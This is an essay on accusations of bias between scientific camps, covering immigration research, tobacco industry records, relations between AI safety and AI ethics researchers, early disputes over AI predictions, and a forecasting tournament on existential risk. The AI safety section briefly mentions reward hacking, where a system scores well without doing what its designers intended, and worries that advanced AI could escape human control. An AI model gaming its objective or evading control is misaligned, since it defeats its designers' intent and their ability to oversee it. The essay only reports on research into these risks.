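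Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports 84 models, 81 of which showed no significant effect. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. Yet Borjas and Breznau had estimated 883 models of their own and, using a more lenient threshold, found an effect in 88 per cent. Each pair of researchers had decided which alternatives were reasonable, so their dispute about whether researchers pick convenient models had turned into one about model choice.

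A reader of the Stats and Society post pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration because they expect it to reduce support for welfare programmes, while many academics on the left hope it will increase that support. Knowing that a researcher favours immigration is therefore not enough to tell which finding he would prefer.

The two pairs also argued about bias. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, called the claim of a coding error "simply false" and saw no reason to correct their conclusions. In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas noted that their critics had checked more than ten studies and found fault with all of them, and suggested that the critics' work "may itself be biased". That record is weak evidence of bias, because people who write critical comments tend to choose studies they already doubt.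 Even if the critics were biased, that would not settle how to code the disciplines.

In *Friends Don't Let Friends Cite George Borjas*, the blogger Noah Smith questioned the motive for the original paper, writing that the idea "seems" to be to make Borjas's own errors look like what every researcher does. He also reported the coding objection, so his criticism did not rest on motive alone, and that objection would be just as strong without the claim about motive. Politics may have shifted these teams' estimates somewhat, or not at all.

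### The tobacco industry's documents

Accusers can prove much more about motive when the accused have left records. In December 1953, after several studies linked smoking with lung cancer, the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. A few weeks later, they announced in hundreds of newspapers that they would fund a committee to research smoking and health. For decades, they told the public that it was still an open question whether smoking caused lung cancer.

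Critics suspected that tobacco companies did not believe their own public statements. In 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received several thousand pages of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson's internal papers, and legal settlements in 1998 forced the industry to release millions more. Brown & Williamson's general counsel had written in a 1963 memo that nicotine was addictive, but in 1994 the heads of the major companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe it was. Another Brown & Williamson memo, from 1969, described doubt as "our product". In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

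An attitude survey could not have revealed this difference between what people said in private and in public. However, the records prove deceit for money, not ideology. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, does allege an ideological motive, attributing the conduct of a few physicists who cast doubt on several environmental and health risks largely to a belief in free markets. One of these physicists had managed research funding for a tobacco company. Records can show who worked for whom, but the historians had to infer the political motive from what the physicists wrote and which causes they supported.

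A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, thirty years before Glantz received the documents, so nobody needed them to learn that. But they did give people a reason to discount what the tobacco companies said about matters outsiders could not check.

### Which charges held up

The tobacco companies' accusers were right that the companies had the alleged motive, that it influenced their statements, and that those statements were false. None of the charges between academic camps has comparable proof. The accusation that evolutionary researchers are conservatives has the least support, since the students in both surveys were overwhelmingly liberal. Pastore found the strongest link between politics and scientific belief, with 22 of 24 scientists on the expected side, but nobody knows how much their politics influenced their scientific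 beliefs. Politics had a much smaller effect in the immigration experiment, if it had any.

The mildest accusation, that people judge a study more favourably when they like its result, also has the most experimental support. It was true of both believers in telepathy and sceptics, so researchers who accuse a rival of this bias should expect to share it. Such biases do not always cancel out. In a field where nearly everyone has the same politics, errors of judgment will tend to lean in one direction, and few colleagues will have a motive to look for them. That may be why the Norwegian researchers, as a group, preferred the study with the left-liberal conclusion.

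## How AI safety and AI ethics researchers treat each other's work

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of AI safety work at OpenAI, told an audience in Texas that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". The mathematician Häggström (2024) quotes this remark in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and calls it overly pointed, though truer than one might wish. Other researchers have since counted hostile papers and joint papers to measure how divided the two communities are.

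### Two communities with a common subject

AI safety researchers mostly study how advanced AI could escape human control or help people cause a catastrophe. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity. In 2016 a group of researchers turned such worries into technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Many people in the field come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, they built their own intellectual community outside academia, and the field still has no peer-reviewed conference of its own.

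AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and decisions that nobody can appeal. They draw on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of technology. Their two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, began in 2018.

Researchers differ on where AI safety ends and AI ethics begins. On the simplest definition, AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which includes work on biased hiring software. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that safety researchers and organizations often talk about their field in ways that conflict with this definition.

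In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers and found that researchers in both fields worry about opaque models, bad benchmarks and weak governance, and try to build human values into machines. The two groups often mean different things by the same words. When studying explanations, an ethics researcher may ask whether someone refused a loan learns anything she can act on, while a safety researcher tries to work out what the model is computing. Some words occur almost only in one field's papers, such as "injustice" in ethics and "backdoor" in safety.

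Researchers in the two fields also explain failures differently. If a hiring program rejects qualified women, a safety researcher is likely to say that its designers specified the wrong objective, and an ethics researcher to ask why a company with a history of rejecting women automated its hiring at all. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, connects such arguments to an older opposition between functionalism and constructivism, and objects to benchmarks that treat a model as an isolated predictor. As in the sociobiology dispute, researchers with different ideas of good evidence can sincerely find each other's work poor.

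### The claim that safety talk distracts from present harms

The most common complaint about AI safety is that it takes attention and money away from harms that are already happening. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* was titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) argues that speculation about existential risk makes it harder to regulate current harms, and urges researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how societies use AI. Both pieces criticize the priorities of AI safety without disputing its scientific standing.

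Safety researchers have made similar arguments about ethics work. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that machines replacing humans as the dominant intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he added that people also urgently need to confront bias and discrimination. Roytburg and Miller describe another complaint, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

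The distraction claim assumes that the two fields compete for a fixed supply of attention. Häggström points out that the supply may grow, because news about killer machines could make people more worried about AI in general, and some of that worry could benefit research on bias. He cites two early tests of this idea. Erich Grunewald found that after two open letters on AI risk in the spring of 2023, several measures of the attention and resources that AI ethics received rose substantially during the rest of the year. ChatGPT had already made the whole subject popular, so ethics might have gained even more without the letters. Daniel Friedrich avoided this problem by running an experiment, in which people who had first read about safety concerns gave more support to work on ethics problems.

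The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim on a larger scale in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants also worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

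These experiments are good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make the public forget about discrimination, but they provide little evidence about funding or legislation. A foundation with a fixed budget that spends more on one thing has to spend less on another, and a parliament may have time for only one bill on AI. Critics who mean that kind of distraction would need evidence from grant records and legislative agendas.

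### Explaining the other side by its motives

Some critics say that people raise safety concerns to distract the public. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more elaborate charge in a 2024 paper. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements with overlapping members: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the distant future matters greatly in deciding what to do now.

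Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific application, but that nobody can properly test "artificial general intelligence" for safety because it is undefined. They then ask why so many people treat building it as an unquestioned goal (abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society). Their answer, quoted in *The TESCREAL Bundle* from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, is that the values behind the goal are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racist, ableist and sexist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build such systems, and that the movement uses "the language of 'safety'" to evade accountability. According to Jaiswal (2025), in the same publication, they advise researchers to build well-scoped systems instead.

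Whether the objection about testing is correct does not depend on anyone's intellectual ancestry, and many safety researchers would accept much of it. Häggström himself writes that nobody has presented a convincing plan for ensuring that a superintelligent system shares human goals. His position is much closer to Gebru and Torres's than the charge of eugenics suggests. He concludes that researchers must work on the problem and may also need to slow AI development, while Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should stop trying to build such systems.

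A movement's origins may be relevant to what kind of future its members want. But the TESCREAL charge depends on treating seven movements as one. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes them as only loosely connected and asks whether the label is informative.

Many safety researchers want to slow AI down, which seems to separate them from people who want to build it as fast as possible. In a podcast that Häggström summarises, Torres replied that the two groups have the same roots, and that these safety researchers will join the race once they think they can control AI. Häggström rejects this but concedes that there is some evidence for it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and their companies kept racing to build it. This is evidence about three executives, but much weaker evidence about safety researchers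 who have never worked for them, such as doctoral students.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues took a calmer approach in their study of the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, and did not call the field unscientific. They describe how web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold the community together and spread its ideas. They also describe its funding, including a large sum that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried promised before his exchange went bankrupt in 2022. They write in the abstract that this culture fuses moral convictions with knowledge claims, and that understanding it is "crucial to evaluating these claims".

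Knowing how a community works can help a reader evaluate its claims. For example, a prize for essays on when AI will take over is likely to produce more essays that take the possibility seriously, but the reader still has to examine their arguments. Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately studied only the AI safety community, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that hardly anyone has done the same for AI ethics. A sociologist following Bloor's symmetry principle would also ask which funders, university departments and political commitments sustain AI ethics.

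Häggström explains the ethicists' views, and he says openly that he sympathizes with the safety side. He first argues that existential risk is real because people can probably build machines far more capable than humans, perhaps soon, and those machines may have goals that conflict with human welfare unless people take great care. He then says that ethicists who dismiss this risk rarely explain why, and that their arguments tend to fail when they do. He infers that they have no strong arguments and looks for psychological causes for their views.

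He suggests three explanations. First, speakers who often joke about the *Terminator* films may come to believe their own jokes. Second, he thinks many ethicists see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups, so they struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. Third, he suggests that his own side's talk of people living millions of years from now may have made the danger seem less urgent than it is.

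Like the biochemists, Häggström first decided that his rivals were wrong and then looked for a cause of their error. Unlike them, he gives his arguments at length and calls his explanation speculative. His speculation about politics is weak. His evidence includes a colleague's recollection that a few AI professionals think it would at least be fair if everyone died, but that recollection is about AI professionals, not AI ethicists. He also assumes that ethicists who gave him poor arguments had no better reasons. Some may have thought the burden of proof was his.

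One of his complaints, which is easy to check, is that Gebru and Torres quoted Hinton's comparison without its last 14 words, in which Hinton says that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention. Cutting those words makes Hinton look indifferent to present harms, though it doesn't change which danger he considers greater. Wilson made a similar complaint about his own critics in 1975.

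### Saying that the other side's work is not science

A harsher criticism is that AI safety has no real subject. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". In a public debate in 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell dismissed it as "just science fiction". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con* (2025) against what they call AI hype. They regard "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term, and think that people who predict doom and people who promise utopia both exaggerate what the software can do.

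Häggström replies that a person in 1920 would have thought a moon landing in 1969 was science fiction. Resemblance to fiction is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a prediction, though it doesn't make the prediction more likely to be true.

Other critics make a claim that evidence can settle. In a 2022 paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite, Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that worries about loss of control presume abilities that deployed systems often lack. They rejected the way safety researchers framed the problem, but safety researchers can respond by testing what systems are able to do, and testing again when new ones appear.

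Comparable attacks from the safety side are harder to find in print. Häggström had expected both camps to accuse each other of stealing attention, but found that calls for the other side to be quieter came overwhelmingly from ethicists. He could cite little from the safety side apart from an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky, and he adds that safety researchers almost never complain to him about ethicists' work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention people who dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers", or say that they work on "non-technical" problems irrelevant to humanity's long-term future, but they do not say how many people talk this way. Calling a problem non-technical can mean that it does not belong to science, or only that the speaker does not know how to program a solution.

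Silence about someone's work may also hide a low opinion of it. A safety researcher who thought fairness research was worthless would have little reason to say so if the two fields never competed for money.

### Counting papers that confront the other field

To measure how the two fields treat each other's work, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers' websites. They distinguished four ways a paper can treat the other field.

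1. In radical confrontation, people actively try to discredit or delegitimize the other side.
2. In disengagement, they refuse to engage with the substance of what the other side says.
3. In compartmentalized coexistence, they share venues and mention each other politely but pursue separate agendas.
4. In critical bridging, they set out their disagreements openly and look for problems to work on together.

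GPT-6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4, one for how much it engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted a score below 3 as low, so each pair of scores put a paper into one of the four modes. They left out 19 papers whose full text they could not obtain.

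| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 95.97% | 94.81% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from ethics and six from safety. This fits Häggström's impression that ethicists attack more often, but the two samples contain different kinds of papers. FAccT and AIES publish critical essays and social science as well as technical work. Much of the safety collection consists of technical papers on topics such as robustness, which offer little reason to attack anybody, and a safety researcher with a grievance can post it on a forum instead. Money may also matter, because the side with fewer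 resources has more reason to protest, as in the fluoridation dispute, while the other side can safely ignore the protest.

The classification is uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by scoring 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations wherever the scores differed, and changed their own scores when they found the explanations convincing. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62. These changes may well have corrected real mistakes, but the revised scores were no longer independent of the model's, so the first two figures are a better measure of its reliability.

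They checked all 172 papers that the model had first assigned to the three rarer modes, but only 100 of the more than 3,300 it had labelled disengaged. Even if all 100 labels had been correct, the model could plausibly have mislabelled up to 3 per cent of the rest, or about 100 papers, which is more than any one of the three rarer modes contains.

The scoring also does not match the definitions of two of the modes, including disengagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as deliberate refusal, but a paper counts as disengaged if it never mentions the other field. A researcher who finds a faster way to detect corrupted training data has little reason to discuss discrimination in hiring. About 40 per cent of the safety papers and 25 per cent of the ethics papers refer to the other field, most only in passing. The figure of 95.4 per cent for both fields together therefore shows that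 researchers seldom discuss each other's positions, but not that they refuse to.

They define radical confrontation as an effort to discredit the other side, but they put a paper in this category if it engages closely with the other field's positions without combining them with its own. A courteous, detailed refutation could therefore get the same scores as an accusation of eugenics. The 32 papers argue with the other field, but far fewer may deny its scientific legitimacy. The scores could also miss some denials, because a paper that dismisses the other field as pseudoscience in a single sentence would score low on engagement.

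In a further analysis of the 163 papers in the three rarer modes, another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded 1,254 cases in which a paper discussed a particular risk or remedy. It classed 71 per cent of these as endorsements, 26 per cent as acceptance with conditions and only 1.4 per cent as disagreement. No person independently checked these judgments. If they are roughly right, even researchers who confront the other field seldom call the specific dangers that worry its researchers overstated. About 44 per cent of the confrontational papers discussed catastrophe and how to frame it, nearly the same share as among the papers that tried to bring the fields together.

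### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration between safety and ethics researchers. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified a paper as "pure safety" if it matched only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if it matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" otherwise, and classified authors by their papers in the same way. Among authors with at least two papers, they report that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties joined people from the same field. The published version gives the figure as over 80 per cent (Roytburg and Miller, 2026).

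The paper's finding that four out of five ties stay within a field is hard to reconcile with its own table of authors. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 27 per cent worked only on safety, 22 per cent only on ethics and 51 per cent on both.

They report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' ties were to other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' ties were to other ethics researchers. The overall share of ties within groups is higher than both, which seems to be because a tie between the groups counts against each group separately but only once in the total. If there are only two groups, these percentages imply 2.77 ties within safety (0.735 ÷ 0.265) and 2.14 within ethics (0.682 ÷ 0.318) for every tie between the groups. That makes 4.92 internal ties out of 5.92, or 83.1 per cent.

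Roytburg and Miller apparently had no third group for mixed authors and probably assigned each one to the closer field, though they do not say so. They describe the 83.1 per cent as ties between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which suggests that they left mixed authors out, but the figure would then have been 100 per cent. By their definitions, a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so the two cannot have written any of these papers together. If they did assign mixed authors to the closer field, someone who published on both subjects but was closer to safety would count as a safety researcher, and her joint papers with other safety researchers would count as evidence of separation.

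The share of mixed authors is also unreliable. The safety keywords include "interpretability" and "jailbreaking", and the ethics keywords include "transparency" and "misinformation". A safety researcher who tests whether people can trick a chatbot into producing misinformation would count as mixed even if they had never read a paper from FAccT. The true share is probably lower than 51 per cent, but these data don't show how much lower.

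Roytburg and Miller's finding that a few people seem to hold the fields together is weaker than it looks. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 86.4 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect everybody.

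They also found that only 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. If the field labels had been shuffled, the figure would have been 21.5 per cent, so the fields are somewhat separate. The figure was 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be this closely connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

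Researchers in the two fields collaborate with each other less than chance would predict. Like the citation records discussed earlier, this shows that the fields are separate but not why. Physical distance may be one reason, since people tend to write papers with colleagues who work nearby, and machine-learning laboratories and law schools are seldom in the same building.

### What researchers say in surveys and interviews

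Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. They asked about research on human beings, such as interviews and experiments with users, which is more common in ethics than in safety. They grouped participants by discipline rather than by safety or ethics because 77 of the 93 identified with more than one area.

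Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did. They also saw less advantage than social researchers did in studying people rather than running automated tests, although Bo and colleagues' fitted model implies that they still preferred to study people when a risk was both serious and present. One technical interviewee suspected that qualitative evidence was "easier to manipulate". Another said she avoided studies of people because she wanted to be accepted as a theorist and feared that colleagues would say she was doing "'woman' research". Such fears can lower a method's standing even if no one voices the criticism or publishes an argument against the method.

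One technical interviewee thought that AI safety researchers were prejudiced against traditional academia because they believed much of the good research had come from outside it.

The participants agreed about dangers more than one would expect from two hostile camps. Bo and colleagues described four risks to them, including human extinction and biased decisions, and the disciplines gave similar ratings of how serious each one was. The only clear difference was that governance researchers thought the risks were more imminent. One interviewee said the two communities' methods differ but "the mental structure is the same".

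Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring the two fields together. Researchers who despise the other field are unlikely to attend, so the sample probably understates hostility. Even there, one interviewee said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that the attempt to bring people together "didn't quite work this year". Bo and colleagues did not ask survey participants whether they regarded the other field as scientific.

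### Outside the journals

Most of the harshest statements in this dispute come from places these studies did not cover. Whittaker's remark appeared in a magazine, Mitchell's came from a public debate, and Torres's argument about cautious researchers joining the race came from a podcast. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss discussions on social media and on forums such as LessWrong, where many safety researchers write.

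*From paperclips to bombs* used a text classifier to track which AI risks people discussed on the forum LessWrong. After the release of ChatGPT, discussion shifted toward tangible risks. Most writers covered the whole range of risks, and the study found no split into ideological camps. This is some evidence that the community doesn't think only about extinction, but the classifier did not measure what people said about AI ethicists.

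Open letters are just as hard to interpret. More than 33,000 people signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the pause as a sign that the two communities share a concern, while Häggström reports that complaints about distraction surged after the 2023 letters. Both can be right, because a researcher may want AI companies to slow down and still dislike a letter's reasons.

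Nobody has yet compared how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers insult each other online. A fair comparison would need a random sample of researchers from both fields and everything they wrote about the other field, in papers and elsewhere. The same researcher might be careful in a journal and contemptuous on social media, and counts based on papers alone would miss the contempt.

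## Disputes over AI predictions and estimates of catastrophic risk

Researchers in artificial intelligence and their critics were questioning each other's honesty decades before social media, and their first big quarrel was about predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics took seriously. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs by then. Predictions with dates should be easier to judge than motives, since anyone can wait and see what happens, but funders have to decide what to support before the date arrives, and in the meantime people who disagree about the future can speculate about each other's motives.

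### Dreyfus and the alchemists

Before the 1967 deadline for Simon's forecasts, the MIT philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared them with what programs had achieved so far in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). A chess program by Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Their Logic Theorist, which used rules of thumb, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a classic work on logic. A program by Hao Wang that used no rules of thumb had proved all 52 in under five minutes. Government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation, which Dreyfus considered the field's clearest failure. In each area, he saw early success followed by unexpected difficulties.

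Dreyfus thought these difficulties had a common cause. A chess player notices the important part of the board without checking every piece, and a reader uses context to understand an ambiguous sentence. In his view, a digital computer could not do either because it works in separate, fully specified steps. He expected computers to do well on simple formal problems, but thought significant progress in chess or translation would require an entirely different kind of machine.

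Dreyfus also criticized the researchers' methods. Newell and Simon compared the steps of a program with what people reported while solving the same problem. They wrote that one program completely explained a person's behaviour, with five exceptions. Dreyfus replied that Galileo could hardly have announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. He said the researchers could treat their theory as a working hypothesis, but that their reasoning was circular. In his view, they excused the programs' failures by assuming that people think in discrete steps, and then cited the programs as evidence for that assumption.

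Dreyfus had so far accused his opponents of error and poor method. He then asked why they were so confident, writing, "When intelligent workers are unanimously dogmatic, there must be a reason." He answered that early success had blinded them and that the idea of intelligence as a continuum had "hypnotized" them. He wrote that remaining optimistic bordered on self-delusion, and he compared them to alchemists who, after distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt, spent centuries trying to make gold.

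Dreyfus, like the biochemists who explained each other's errors, attributed his opponents' belief to something other than evidence, but he blamed an old philosophical assumption rather than their politics or careers. He came close to denying the legitimacy of one branch of the field when he wrote that research on simulating human thought departed from acceptable scientific procedure. But he specified the fault, and he said anyone willing to accept empirical evidence had only to compare the promises with the results.

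### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, responded with a long draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He argued that Dreyfus got his facts wrong on almost every page. Much of the memo is technical and easy to check. For example, Dreyfus had written that a draughts program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert estimated that a player has about seven legal moves per turn. Looking twenty moves ahead would therefore mean examining 7²⁰, or about 80 quadrillion, sequences, which would take a computer some 2,500 years at a millionth of a second each. Papert allowed that Dreyfus might have meant "up to twenty", but then the sentence no longer distinguished draughts from chess, as Dreyfus needed it to.

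Papert also disputed the claim of stagnation. Dreyfus had noted that a robot at MIT took minutes to pick up a block. Papert said the delay came from the electronic eye, which the researchers had chosen because it made their programs easier to change. He added that they cut the time to a tenth while Dreyfus's article was in press. He said that an outsider who judges every experiment by how intelligent the machine looks will mistake specialized work for failure. An engineer who improves the metal in an aeroplane's wing contributes to aviation without building an aeroplane.

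Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play against a program by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, and it beat him easily. When a newsletter printed the game beside his sentence, Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact about the present, not made a prediction. That was fair, but he had used the sentence to support a prediction.

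In a chapter headed "Liars?", Papert answered Dreyfus's charge that Simon had hidden his difficulties. Dreyfus had said that Simon's 1962 article on chess gave the impression that a computer champion was close. Papert replied that the article was about rules for people to follow by hand, and that a report published four months later called existing chess programs mediocre. Dreyfus had quoted that report himself. Papert also found that Dreyfus had cut off a quotation from the mathematician Norbert Wiener just before Wiener said that chess programs sometimes "go very wrong and commit absurdities". Readers can check a charge of misquotation against the original text, which they can't do for most accusations in such disputes.

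Papert also questioned Dreyfus's motives. "Dreyfus has metaphysical reasons to be worried," he wrote, and he had good evidence. Dreyfus belonged to phenomenology, a philosophical tradition that starts from how people experience the world, and in a 1967 article he had said that highly intelligent machines would be "acutely embarrassing to phenomenologists and existentialists". Papert thought that many readers praised Dreyfus because they liked his conclusions, and that Dreyfus's arguments were rationalizations that concealed deeper worries about machines.

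Dreyfus had been unusually plain in print about the motive that Papert attributed to him. But pointing to that motive does not answer Dreyfus's objection about circular reasoning, and Papert's technical refutation of the passages about draughts and the robot did not depend on it.

In 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon had been badly wrong about the timing, and Dreyfus had been wrong that chess would need a different kind of computer. Each had pointed out something the other side was slow to accept, and people could tell who was right about what without a theory of either man's psychology.

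### Lighthill on the builders of robots

The next dispute began when Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for a personal view of artificial intelligence, a field outside his own. The council was receiving more and more applications for work on the subject. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report*, by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), contains his survey and comments by four other scientists.

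Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he placed between them, was building robots, and it included programs that played games or stacked imaginary blocks. He found respectable if disappointing progress in A and C but much less in B, and he doubted that B was useful enough to the other two to hold the field together.

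Lighthill's main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Papert's memo gives about 30 legal moves for a typical chess position, so a program that looks four moves ahead has to consider 810,000 sequences, and one that looks six ahead has to consider 729 million. A computer 900 times faster would see only two moves further. Lighthill thought researchers had failed to recognise what this meant for programs intended to handle large amounts of knowledge.

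Lighthill then wondered why people built robots. He mentioned the serious reasons, then the long fascination with artificial people in stories such as *Frankenstein*. He also repeated a suggestion that men do creative work to compensate for being unable to give birth. If so, he wrote, building robots might be the ideal compensation. He called the relationship between robot and builder "pseudo-maternal", and cited as evidence that most robots operated in something like a child's world, where they played games, did puzzles and built towers of bricks.

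He called the hypothesis highly uncertain and said his own view might be quite wrong. He also gave a better explanation for the bricks, which was that computers of the time were too weak for anything more complicated. But he offered psychological explanations only for the category of work he respected least. He did not ask what emotional need might lead someone to study the cerebellum, or fluid dynamics, his own subject. Laudan's arationality assumption would make this selective use of psychological explanation a rule.

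Lighthill's argument did not depend on the remark. Without it, he would still have had the failed translation programs, the combinatorial explosion and the poor results in robotics as evidence. According to an overview published with the online edition, the report as a whole caused a massive loss of confidence in artificial intelligence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

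### McCarthy argues from the field's aims

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped found the field, ignored the remark about motherhood. His *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”* argues that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main scientific purpose, which was to understand how any system, whether a person, an animal or a machine, can represent information and solve problems. Chess, for instance, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Judging robots only by what they did for industry or biology made sense if the field had no aims of its own, but McCarthy held that it did.

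McCarthy answered several of Lighthill's disappointments in detail. Lighthill had pointed out that ordinary engineering methods could land an aeroplane automatically. McCarthy agreed, because an airport has radio signals and a clear, straight runway. But he said that landing on an unprepared dirt strip was a different problem, because the system would have to tell the strip apart from a road and there might be cows on it. He also said that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed their rules of thumb to reduce it.

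McCarthy then partly agreed that the field had deserved the attack. He complained of papers that said a computer had done something new but didn't explain how it had done so. He wrote that some colleagues had believed so strongly in their general schemes that they published predictions that failed. He described the field's success as moderate, with progress perhaps faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical sciences.

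McCarthy did nearly the opposite of asymmetrical accounting for error. He described over-optimism and bad habits on his own side, and criticized Lighthill by pointing out what Lighthill had overlooked. He also bet £250 that chess programs would be better than experienced amateurs by 1978, and lost when the Scottish player David Levy won his match against a program that year. A bet like this lets two people settle a disagreement without discussing each other's character, if they can agree on a date and a test.

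### Forecasting the end of humanity

Researchers can't rely on bets to compare opinions about human extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, organized a large tournament instead. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the tournament brought together experts on various catastrophic risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants, roughly half from each group, considered artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

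Hadshar, who described the tournament with the institute, writes that participants went through four stages between June and October. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could earn prizes for accurate forecasts and for persuading others. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, so that the two groups would converge on good estimates.

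Months of structured argument hardly changed experts' or superforecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a secondary summary, gives the median estimate as 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. The same institute ran a smaller project, an adversarial collaboration, whose participants started even further apart.

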